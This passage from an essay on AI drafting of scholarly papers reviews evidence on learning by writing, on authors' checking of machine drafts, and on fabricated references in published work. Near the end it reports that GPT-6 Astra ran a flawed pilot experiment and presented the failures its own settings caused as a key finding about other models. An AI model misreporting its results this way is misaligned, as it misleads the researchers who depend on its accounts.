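Limits by type of text are easier to state. A journal might let a tool draft the methods section but require people to write the discussion section and all opinion pieces.

The main argument for this is that routine passages can be delegated because their content is settled before anyone words it. The nap researcher is unlikely to change her mind about anything by writing the description of her reaction-time test. Fourie thinks composing is easiest to separate from judging in a settled methods description and hardest in an original argument about unsettled evidence, so delegation is most dangerous in original arguments.

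The JAMA Network bans AI drafting of opinion pieces, partly because they must represent the author's own reasoning. An author can check the facts in a machine-drafted letter, but she has no record of her own opinion to check the draft against, and she may not have formed an opinion until she read it. Discussion sections share some of this problem.

A paper's headings are only a rough guide to which passages are settled. The nap researcher also has to justify using a sleepiness questionnaire in her methods section, and that justification could undermine her whole interpretation. Rudkin treats a limitations paragraph, which may look routine, as a statement of what the study can and can't claim. Journals already disagree about whether a tool may summarize earlier work.

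A limit by task would fit the reasons for restricting drafting better than a limit by type of text. The tool could put into words only what the author had already decided. But a finished paper doesn't show who did which task, whereas any editor can recognize a letter. Limits by type of text therefore make most sense for whole genres, such as letters and commentaries. Within a research article they are cruder, because some passages left to the tool will need the author's thought.

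The author may also misjudge which passages are settled. Requarth doubts that researchers can tell useful struggle from wasted effort, and Blekhman's experience with grant proposals that looked easy suggests the same problem. Brownlie would rather rely on individual scholars' judgement than on blanket rules, but Requarth distrusts that judgement.

### Whether a quick outline counts

A human-first rule has to specify how much the human must write. *Towards transparent, robust use of LLMs in writing peer reviewed publications* describes how a team wrote a paper on an AI system that measures the size of sediment grains in streambeds. The team completed the research, made the figures and wrote some initial text. They then had an LLM draft topic sentences to tell a compelling story, along with paragraphs based on what they had written. The team wrote first, but topic sentences carry much of a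 paper's emphasis, so the LLM may still have done a good part of what Fourie calls narrative design.

The nap researcher's notes are a harder case. She wrote "reaction time better; sleepiness same, maybe people judge own fatigue badly; errors, don't oversell", which took her perhaps a minute. The notes contain some evidence, a possible explanation and one caution, but no research question or clear main claim, so they fall short of the account Fourie describes.

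The notes are better than they look as a standard for judging a draft. If the tool attributes the sleepiness scores to grogginess, she can see from the notes that the idea wasn't hers. If the draft opens with medication errors, she can see from "don't oversell" that she should move them. But the notes are almost useless as practice in thinking, since she saw the problem with her questionnaire only when she wrote the explanation out.

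How much she should write therefore depends on the purpose of the rule. Brief notes may be enough for an experienced researcher who mainly wants to avoid being led by the tool's draft. A doctoral student learning to interpret results needs to write out the argument in full sentences. In either case, the text should be specific enough to give its author grounds for rejecting a draft. "Discuss sleepiness" is too vague to rule anything out, so the author might instead write, "The nurses felt no less sleepy, probably because people judge their own fatigue badly, which makes the questionnaire a weak measure."

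She could still ask a tool for an outline, retype it and call it her own. A supervisor would probably find out within minutes by asking her to explain it, but a journal editor sees only the finished paper.

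## Does writing the draft build the researcher's understanding?

The strict position depends on the prediction that researchers will understand their papers less well if a tool drafts them. Nobody has properly tested this on working researchers. The evidence comes from studies of how people compose, school lessons in which pupils write about what they are learning, and recent experiments on students and paid volunteers who worked with and without AI.

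Understanding this paper is also different from being able to write the next one. The nap researcher might carefully check a machine's draft and know every weakness in her discussion section, but still be no better at interpreting her next results alone. A professor who skips the writing might miss the flaw in the sleepiness questionnaire without losing any skill.

### Planning, wording and reviewing

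Linda Flower and John Hayes asked people to say aloud whatever they were thinking while they composed, and found that they moved back and forth between planning, writing and revising, rather than finishing each stage in turn as textbooks used to describe. *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981) describes three processes, any of which can interrupt the others. Planning includes generating ideas, organizing them and setting goals. "Translating" means putting the plan into words, and reviewing means evaluating and revising the text. Writers often change their goals because of what they learn while writing.

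The nap researcher, for example, was halfway through writing a sentence when she found the flaw in her questionnaire and had to go back to planning. If a tool writes the draft, it does the wording and much of the planning, and she only reviews the result. She can still learn from reviewing if she questions the draft instead of just tidying it.

Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia explained in *The Psychology of Written Composition* (1987) why some people get so little out of writing. Novices mostly tell what they already know. They write down whatever the topic brings to mind that seems to fit, use each sentence as a cue for the next, and stop when they run out. Skilled writers more often change what they know as they write, because they work on what to tell the reader and what to believe about the subject at the same time, and each problem keeps raising questions about the other. For example,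 a researcher deciding how to present a study may realize that readers will ask why the nurses in it felt no less sleepy, and then have to consider whether the questionnaire works.

A discussion section is riskier to delegate than a list of laboratory equipment, perhaps because a researcher can develop her ideas while writing the discussion, whereas even an expert writing the list only records what she already knows. But a researcher who delegates the discussion loses something only if she would have done more than write down her existing opinions.

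In The Transmitter, Requarth summarizes a different account based on connectionist models, which represent knowledge as a web of links instead of a store of statements. On this account, a writer may understand something that she cannot retrieve from memory as a statement and can access only by composing the text.

The two accounts differ on how much a researcher can discover by outlining. If discovery comes from working on problems of content and presentation, a researcher could do much of it in a detailed outline and let a tool write the sentences, as Fourie suggests. If it comes from writing the sentences, an outline won't be enough. Think-aloud studies can't settle this, because they show that writers change their minds while composing, but not that they would have understood less by working another way.

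### What pupils learn by writing

In *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (2020), Steve Graham, Sharlene Kiuhara and Meade MacKay combined 56 experiments with pupils in grades 1 to 12. Writing about the material improved learning by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, enough to put the average pupil who wrote ahead of about 62% of those who didn't. The effect was about the same in all three subjects, and for younger and older pupils.

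An earlier meta-analysis by Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson (2004) also found a small benefit. It was larger when teachers prompted students to reflect on what they did and didn't understand, and smaller when the writing assignments were longer. So the benefit doesn't seem to come simply from producing a lot of text, which fits Bereiter and Scardamalia's account.

This is good evidence that writing helps people learn, but it bears only indirectly on the dispute about AI. The experiments compare writing with not writing, whereas an author with an AI tool chooses between writing a draft and checking one. The pupils were also learning things their teachers already knew, while a researcher is trying to work out something nobody knows. Writing the draft could be more valuable to her because she has no textbook to correct her, but the school experiments can't show whether it is.

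### Knowing the text one has just produced

The best-known experiment on writing with AI, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), recorded the brain activity of 54 participants as they wrote essays over three sessions, each using an LLM, a search engine or no tool. The LLM users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from what they had just written. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the LLM users wrote without a tool and the unaided writers used the LLM. The former LLM users still showed reduced connectivity, which the researchers took as a sign of under-engagement. They called the overall effect "cognitive debt".

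The study has already influenced at least the debate about policy. When Requarth's graduate programme discussed banning AI from theses, a colleague cited the study in support of a ban.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* is too weak to show that writing the draft builds the researcher's understanding. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study would have needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also found that the paper's results and discussion sections report opposite findings for quoting in the fourth session. Weaker brain connectivity does not necessarily mean less thinking, since it may reflect a change of strategy or a shift in attention.

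Their most important objection is to the quoting test, because a person who can't recite a sentence may still understand the argument. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers. The people who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who had no tool, so relying on a tool does not always weaken recall. The most likely explanation of the quoting result is that people remember sentences better if they wrote them, which is not very surprising and is only weak evidence about understanding.

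*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes a larger experiment with better measures. The researchers asked 393 American adults to imagine they were on a city council deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. Depending on their group, they could use a chatbot that had all the documents for the whole time, only the first third, only the final third or not at all. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments of their reliability. Afterwards, participants summarized the documents from memory and judged whether eight statements about them were true.

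| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes | Statements judged correctly, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 of 7 | 54.6% |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 of 7 | 59.4% |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 of 7 | 55.4% |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 of 7 | 57.9% |

People given 10 minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start, while people given 30 minutes did better if they began without it. This overall reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, although the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes could be. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered about one document fewer than people who never had it, but they understood basic facts from the documents just as well.

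The extra 20 minutes helped people who started alone find about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people who had the chatbot from the start found almost none. This is a better reason for people to work alone before using a chatbot than anything in the MIT study. Participants who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than people with no chatbot. Eight of them had at first given only arguments against the offer, then used the chatbot to add arguments in favour.

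Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied with when they had the chatbot. If researchers are no better at judging their own thinking, they will not notice when a tool has kept them from having an idea, much as Requarth suspects.

But few participants pasted the chatbot's text into their essays, so the experiment tested reading and arguing with a chatbot's help more than checking a complete machine draft. The material was also new to them. The nap researcher has worked with her data for months and already knows it well, though a chatbot might still keep her from finding a third explanation for the sleepiness scores.

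### When AI helps students learn

One experiment poses a problem for the strict position. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write a timed essay on it with or without AI. They supervised the students in person, then tested them without AI immediately afterwards and again a week later. The students allowed to use AI scored higher on the first test and, by a smaller margin, on the second.

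They learned more partly because they spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. They also enjoyed the work more. Lin's argument for cognitive offloading predicts this result, which goes against a simple version of "writing is thinking" in which every minute taken from writing is a loss.

Students who used the tool as a tutor kept their gains, though, while the gains of those who had it write for them faded. A support-only rule would allow the tutoring and forbid the writing, so this result favours it over a total ban or unrestricted drafting. But Contractor and Reyes randomized access to AI, not how students used it. The students who had the tool write for them may have cared less about the topic to begin with, in which case they would have forgotten more of it anyway.

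The students who used AI lost their lead over those who worked without it but did not fall behind them, so the fading is not evidence of harm. A researcher writing up her results has usually done most of the reading already, so she may gain less than these students did from having more time for it.

Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, split 24 students into three groups of eight. One group had no LLM, one had unlimited use of one, and one could make at most three requests to an LLM that gave short, general guidance. Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit their essay as independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. The essays were of similar quality. Students with unlimited access took longest, averaging about 30 minutes, compared with 22 or 23 for those without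 an LLM.

The study had so few students that each one accounts for more than 12 percentage points. It suggests that limits on a tool can preserve a writer's sense of ownership, but it didn't test what anyone had learned, so it doesn't show whether those limits also preserve understanding. It also can't separate the effect of the cap on requests from that of the vaguer answers.

### Solving the next problem without help

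Fourie's equation for judgement predicts that if a tool replaces an author's own practice, she will do worse on new problems without it. The best-known evidence comes from secondary-school mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, later published in PNAS), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils practice problems with one of two GPT-4 tutors or with no AI.

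One AI tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT and raised pupils' practice grades by 48%, but when they lost access to it, they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. The researchers said pupils had used it as a "crutch". Another tutor, with instructions designed to protect learning, raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

The pupils were practising known procedures on problems with right answers, so we can infer little from the result about composing an argument. It does show that a person's work with a tool can improve while her ability to work without it gets worse.

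Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online to test for the same effect in adults, and for an effect on motivation. Some participants had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the correct solutions, but lost access without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and nobody lost money for skipping or for a wrong answer, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

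In the first experiment, which used fractions, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group solved 74%. Part of that gap may be artificial. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, which removed people who were bad at fractions from the control group but not from the AI group, where the AI sidebar had given them the answers. The second experiment screened people with a test beforehand, and the gap was smaller, with the AI group at 71% and the control group at 77%. In the third, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the control group 89%.

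The evidence on giving up is less consistent. The AI group skipped more problems in all three experiments, but in the second and largest, the difference (10% versus 7%) could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. Another possibility is that people never find out what they can do by themselves.

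How people used the tool seems to matter here too. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and the control group solved 77%. But people who had the tool and said they never used it solved 89%. Since the tool can't have helped people who didn't use it, they were probably more able or more determined, even though the groups had done similarly well on the easy problems beforehand. So some of the apparent harm from asking for answers may come from differences between the people who asked for them and those who didn't.

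These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately afterwards. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The participants also had little reason to care about fractions, whereas a researcher's career depends on her next paper, so she may keep working where they would have skipped a problem.

Newer tools are unlikely to remove the problem just by being more accurate. The sidebar in Liu and colleagues' experiments already had the right answers, and people still did worse once it was removed. A meta-analysis of generative AI in universities, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no reliable difference between model versions in their effect on learning. But it compared ChatGPT-3.5 with ChatGPT-4, which are both far behind the models researchers use now.

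### Learning to be a researcher

Among researchers, unaided performance matters most for doctoral students, because a doctorate is supposed to develop it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) warns of "capacity depletion" in doctoral training. It argues that generative AI takes over the thinking, whereas a calculator takes over only a narrow procedure. Students absorb the unwritten knowledge of their discipline by struggling through a poor first draft, so removing the struggle improves today's text but leaves them less independent later.

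The paper's argument is more specific to doctoral students than its evidence is. It cites two preregistered experiments on people learning to program, in which access to an LLM did not affect learning on average. Participants who had it generate solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. The paper also relies on the MIT study, including its finding that the effects persisted after the tool was withdrawn. That finding comes from the session that only 18 people attended.

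Existing studies of graduate students don't measure understanding. *GenAI dependence and graduate students' research creativity* reports that students who depended more on generative AI collaborated better with it, and that better collaboration went with more creative research. The link was stronger for students who relied on AI as an instrument than for those with a deeper, "existential" dependence. These are correlations, so it is equally possible that creative students find more uses for the tools. A student can also have creative ideas while using an LLM but be unable to defend them without it.

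Some students have decided for themselves which parts of writing they want to keep doing. For *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), Bodei, Brumby and colleagues surveyed 107 students at British universities, only seven of them doctoral students, and interviewed 12 postgraduates on a course that permits AI in an assistive role. In the survey, 44% said they used AI while drafting. About half of those had it improve a rough paragraph of their own, which counts as support, and a third had it turn bullet points into paragraphs, which counts as drafting.

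The interviewees disagreed about which parts of the work to do themselves. One group, concerned mainly with the quality of the finished text, did the early work without AI. One of them built the structure alone because that was where the sources turned into an argument, and another valued "that muddy area of getting dirty and being stuck". The group was happy to have AI polish the result, and one member thought it hardly mattered who chose the wording.

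Another group, concerned mainly with learning, used AI to explore ideas and understand difficult papers, then wrote the text themselves. One said, "I don't use it for analysis, that part has to be mine." Another avoided using it for interpretation because the student's personality came through there. A third said that without writing an argument out, "I don't really understand what I'm saying."

The students who cared most about speed had fewer such limits. One gave the tool notes, took back a paragraph and edited it down.

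These students disagree much as Fourie and O'Sullivan do. The first group believes the thinking happens in planning, so a tool can write the sentences, while the second believes it happens in writing the sentences themselves. Both may be right about themselves, since people compose in different ways, or one group may be wrong about where its understanding comes from. We can't tell which from the interviews, because Bodei and colleagues recorded what students believe and did not test what they had learned. The 12 interviewees also came from a single programme in human–computer interaction and knew more about AI than most students do.

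Even careful researchers could misjudge which parts of a paper are important. One let ChatGPT largely inspire an introduction "because it's not the important part". In many papers, though, the introduction is where the author decides what question the results will answer.

Jennifer Rohn, the scientist who complained about polished drafts in *In which generative AI interferes with scientific training*, describes how she learned to write papers. Her first manuscript as a doctoral student came back covered in red ink explaining why each passage was bad and suggesting how to fix it. By her fourth paper, she had learned to write concisely, answer objections in advance and lead a reader through an argument, and her supervisor made only a few small changes.

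Much of what Rohn describes is skill at persuading readers, which differs from skill at interpreting data. But an author must think of an objection to answer it in advance, and a trainee who has practised this on four papers is better prepared to see that a questionnaire might not measure what it is supposed to.

Rohn also recounts an essay in Science by Bastien Le Guellec, an early-career clinician scientist whose supervisor used to return his drafts heavily corrected. He began using ChatGPT to draft his papers, and the more he relied on it, the more his supervisor praised them. Over time, he enjoyed the work less and no longer felt proud of it. He also came to suspect that ChatGPT's drafts matched the story he wanted to believe, whereas writing papers himself had tended to expose the weak points in his arguments. He went back to writing his own drafts.

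This is the closest thing to a case of the mechanism in a real researcher, and it also points to a problem with supervision. A supervisor's praise normally suggests that a junior scientist is improving, but here it increased as he did less of the thinking. Still, this is one person's memory of his own thinking, which people tend to judge badly, and he noticed and corrected the problem without any rule.

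### Researchers who already have the skill

The best evidence that experts can lose skills to AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in about 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in about 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Requarth mentions similar evidence from aviation of faster skill decay.

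The colonoscopy study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a quick perceptual skill that doctors use many times a day. Interpreting a study takes weeks and draws on knowledge that a researcher also uses when she teaches, reviews papers and argues with colleagues. Her judgement probably fades more slowly, but the colonoscopy study is a good reason not to assume that expertise protects her completely.

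When a tool writes the draft, an expert may lose more understanding of the paper at hand than a novice does. If Bereiter and Scardamalia are right, novices mostly write down what they already know, while experts change their minds as they write. A first-year student who uses the tool may then miss only a fairly unproductive hour, but a professor may miss the hour in which she would have found the flaw in her paper. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* offers a little support from other kinds of creative work. It found that giving people a passive role early on can lower both their satisfaction and the quality of the result, and that stronger writers may suffer more from it. But this evidence is about the quality of the text, not the writer's understanding of it.

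An expert also has more ways to make up for the loss. She knows the rival explanations and can check a draft against them, and she has colleagues who will ask hard questions. A new doctoral student may lack both that knowledge and such colleagues.

The student results therefore apply only partly to scholars. They apply best to doctoral students early in their training, who are also learning a skill and whose supervisors are also likely to judge them by assisted work. The risk to these students' unaided performance justifies caution, even though no experiment has followed doctoral students as they wrote their papers. For established researchers, the student experiments are weak evidence about lasting skills. They are not much better as evidence about a particular paper, because the participants had first seen their topic minutes earlier and had no results of their own to interpret.

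Requarth thinks the decisive study will probably never exist, because nobody could randomly assign enough established scientists to write their own grant applications or delegate them to AI, and then follow their careers for a decade. That is probably true of careers, but a much shorter experiment could test whether researchers understand their own papers. Researchers with finished results could draw lots to either write a discussion section themselves or check one drafted by a tool. A week later, without the text, they would answer objections from a specialist who didn't know which group they were in. A third group could write a full outline and let the tool supply the sentences, which would also show whether understanding comes from planning the section or from writing the sentences.

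## Do authors catch the errors in drafts they did not write?

People who would let AI tools draft scholarly text are relying on authors to check the result. If authors check well, who wrote the first version matters much less, but if they regularly miss serious problems, taking responsibility for the text is little more than a formality.

Some errors are easy to catch. If the draft of the nap study gives the wrong number of nurses, the researcher can check it against her table. Errors in sentences that look fine are harder to catch.

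### How a careful reader can miss an error

Suppose the researcher is checking the discussion section that the tool wrote from her table. She asks whether the grogginess explanation is plausible, and keeps it because it is. She would do better to ask what else could explain the scores, but nothing in the draft prompts her to. Fourie worries about this kind of anchoring, which can affect even an author who reads every word.

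An author's attention may also slip because the tool is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, note that this bias can lead people to accept false information from a system and to overlook problems the system has missed. A more accurate tool can make the bias worse. With invented numbers, if a tool makes 5 errors per hundred sentences and the author catches 90% of them, half an error remains on average. If a better tool makes only 1 error per hundred sentences, but she relaxes and catches 50%, the same half an error remains.

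Fluent prose can also make an unsupported premise easy to miss. The draft might say, "Because many nurses woke from deep sleep, their sense of fatigue lagged behind their recovery." The researcher will probably think about the second half, which makes the main claim. The first half states as fact that many nurses woke from deep sleep, but her study didn't record sleep stages. In her own notes she might have written "deep sleep??" and noticed at once that she had no evidence for it.

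### Editing 891 abstracts

Hazra and colleagues ran the most relevant randomized trial, a simulated conference in which people edited abstracts for submission. They took 45 computer-science papers published in 2024 and had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each from extracts of the paper. They recruited 297 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, and gave each three abstracts to edit. Some people edited the published human abstracts and others edited the AI versions. Only some people in each group knew where the abstracts came from.

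Participants earned $15, plus $15 more if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their three abstracts. The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published one without knowing how the edited one had been produced. An abstract was accepted if at least two of its three reviewers scored it above 50 on a 100-point scale, where 50 meant as good as the original.

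The researchers measured editing by the number of characters a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the supplied abstract into the edited one.

| Supplied abstract | Editor knew the source | Average edit, in characters | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

People who didn't know the source of the abstracts changed the AI ones less than the human ones. They also found the AI abstracts more readable, and the more readable they found an abstract, the more confident they were in their edited version. Participants with doctorates, however, changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones. Hazra and colleagues suspect that experienced writers recognize the oddities of AI prose, while less experienced writers mistake its fluency for quality.

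The carefully edited AI abstracts did at least as well with reviewers as the human ones. Reviewers accepted them most often when the editors knew that an AI had written them, although the differences could be due to chance. It isn't clear why knowing would help. The amount of editing doesn't explain it, since the editors who knew made slightly smaller changes, and across the trial abstracts with larger changes were accepted more often.

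This result favors machine drafting, but the trial did not test whether people catch errors. Hazra and colleagues planted no mistakes in the abstracts and had checked by hand that the extracts behind them were accurate. The participants were also summarizing someone else's finished research, so they had no interpretation of their own for the AI version to displace.

One pair of examples shows how framing can survive editing. The published abstract of a paper on 3D modelling opens by presenting the new model. The AI version opens with the importance of 3D shapes for entertainment, virtual reality and healthcare. Two people who edited the AI version kept that opening and worked on the wording, and one replaced "circumvents" with "overcomes". The opening is harmless in this case, but if the nap researcher edited the same way, her paper would still begin with medication errors.

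### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Reading a draft may change the opinions an author uses to judge it. Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). About 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to favour one answer. Those who used the assistant were more likely to argue for its side, and their opinions in a later survey had shifted the same way.

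Warning people about biased suggestions doesn't seem to help much. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues report two further experiments with more than 2,500 people. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift in their attitudes.

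A researcher is better placed to resist her tool's influence than these participants were, because she knows her data and no one has deliberately slanted the tool. But she may not yet have a firm view on why the nurses felt no less sleepy, and she can easily accept the first explanation she reads. In the contaminated-water experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people who had a chatbot from the start found almost no arguments beyond the ones it gave them.

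Making people think before they see the advice may work better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. An AI system advised them and was sometimes wrong. Some participants simply saw its suggestion, in some cases with an explanation. Others had to decide for themselves before seeing it, wait for it to appear, or click to request it.

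People were less likely to follow bad advice when they faced these obstacles than when they saw a suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed some of it. The obstacles most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so toolmakers have little commercial reason to build them.

Deciding before seeing the suggestion is close to Fourie's human-first order, so the result gives that order some support. But each meal required one small decision, whereas a discussion section contains dozens of claims, and the author would not think to decide most of them in advance. And in the experiment with biased advisers that Fourie cites, reasoning privately first made little difference.

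### What current models get wrong

The abstracts in the trial came from a 2024 model, and drafts have improved since. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met that standard, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

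Like the abstract that Mills rewrote, a draft with these faults may contain no false sentences. An author can notice the faults only if she has her own view of which findings matter.

Epoch's October test used slightly older models, the best of which met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more worrying example from the test, a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models can do, although its own faulty setup had caused them.

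An author checking a paper based on that experiment could confirm that 22% of the runs had failed. To find the mistake, she would have to ask why they failed and go back to the settings, as scientists do when they get a surprising result of their own. People may be less inclined to do this when the result comes with an explanation.

The author can also ask an AI to check the draft. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives some reason for optimism, since the agents' reviews of their own work raised many of the problems that human experts later found. But the agents then mostly added caveats to their findings and continued in the same unpromising direction. Such caveats can make a draft look more careful without improving it. The models in Epoch's November test also preferred their own output to better human work, so an AI reviewer is more useful for listing possible problems than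 for deciding whether the draft is good.

Epoch's tasks include graphic design and analysing data centres, and the scores reflect one organization's standard, so they don't measure how often an AI-drafted journal article contains a serious error. No one seems to have measured how many such errors authors catch, either.

### References to papers that do not exist

Fabricated references are an indirect measure of whether authors check drafts. They are among the easiest errors to catch, because an author can search for the title and see whether the paper exists. If one appears in a published paper, the authors probably never looked it up.

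The largest audit of biomedical journals appeared in The Lancet in May. Maxim Topaz and colleagues took references that carried a DOI or a PubMed number, both permanent identifiers for papers, and checked whether the identifier led to the paper described. They counted a reference as fabricated if the identifier did not lead to that paper and the title was missing from the major databases. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

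In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fake, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched large databases for every cited title. Even before ChatGPT, a small share of titles had no match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers subtracted that share and treated the remaining unmatched titles as fabricated. By August 2025, these made up 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

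Topaz and colleagues' audit in the Lancet found 4,046 fabricated references in three years of PubMed Central articles, while Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for August 2025 alone. Much of the gap probably arises because the Lancet audit left out more than 28 million references that had no identifier, such as a DOI. A paper that doesn't exist has no DOI of its own, so the audit could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried an identifier belonging to something else. Its figures are therefore likely to be far too low, though Zhao's may wrongly count some real works that are missing from the databases.

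At computer-science conferences the counts vary just as much.

- Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, searched for 2.2 million references from AI and security conferences, and 16 people spent about a month checking the suspicious ones by hand. They found invalid references in 1.61% of papers from 2025.
- Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, counted invented works and references with substantially wrong author lists. About one in 20 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two in 2025.
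- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 fabricated references among 464 suspects in computing education. At the field's main conference, the number still rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

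The figure of one in 20 comes from RefChecker, an automated checker, and such tools raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such tools on 104 references they had verified by hand. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. Russinovich and colleagues used a strict definition and searched again for unresolved cases, so their audit should be more accurate than RefChecker was in that test, but it is still less certain than a count that people confirmed.

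*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) made an even larger correction. Its first version reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. The revised version, which took the references of 50 surveys from their source files, puts the rate at about 0.14%. Most of the original figure came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references.

Even by the lower counts, some authors skip the simplest check, which is whether a reference exists. Their co-authors, reviewers and editors usually don't catch the fabricated references either. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 usable responses, 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of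 reviewers said they did not examine references thoroughly.

But the counts don't show that authors in general fail to check. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to generate references, even the most reliable one invented 14% of them. An author who pasted in ten references from that model would have about a 78% chance of including a fake. Fake references are far rarer than that in published papers, so most authors must be looking references up, finding them without an LLM, or using tools that search for real papers. The audits count only the fakes that were published, and nobody knows how many fakes authors deleted before then.

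Less experienced authors seem more likely to let fabricated references through. On arXiv, senior authors on papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers without them. Larger teams also had lower rates of fabricated references, perhaps because a co-author recognized that a cited paper didn't exist. Some of the fabricated references may not have come from an LLM, since paper mills and dishonest authors invent them too. But Zhao and colleagues found more of them in papers whose prose showed stronger signs of LLM use.

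Checking whether references exist is at least cheap, since an automated scan costs about four cents a paper, according to Russinovich and colleagues. The scan raises false alarms, so a person would still have to check what it flagged, but that is a small job for an author who knows her field. These checks would address one of the problems behind the JAMA Network's ban on AI-generated references and spare honest authors the penalties that arXiv now imposes for unchecked text.

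### Real papers cited for claims they do not make

Suppose the draft of the nap study cites a real paper to show that people wake groggy from short naps, but the participants in that paper slept for two hours. The title, authors and DOI are correct, so every checking tool above would pass the reference. The researcher has to read the paper to catch the error.

Zhao and colleagues think misuse of this kind is more common than fabrication, but they don't measure it, and there appears to be no reliable figure for how often it occurs in papers that an LLM drafted. A tool that reads the cited paper can still misread it. Parkinson found that models often confuse what a paper studied with what it only mentioned, a mistake that would produce a bad citation.

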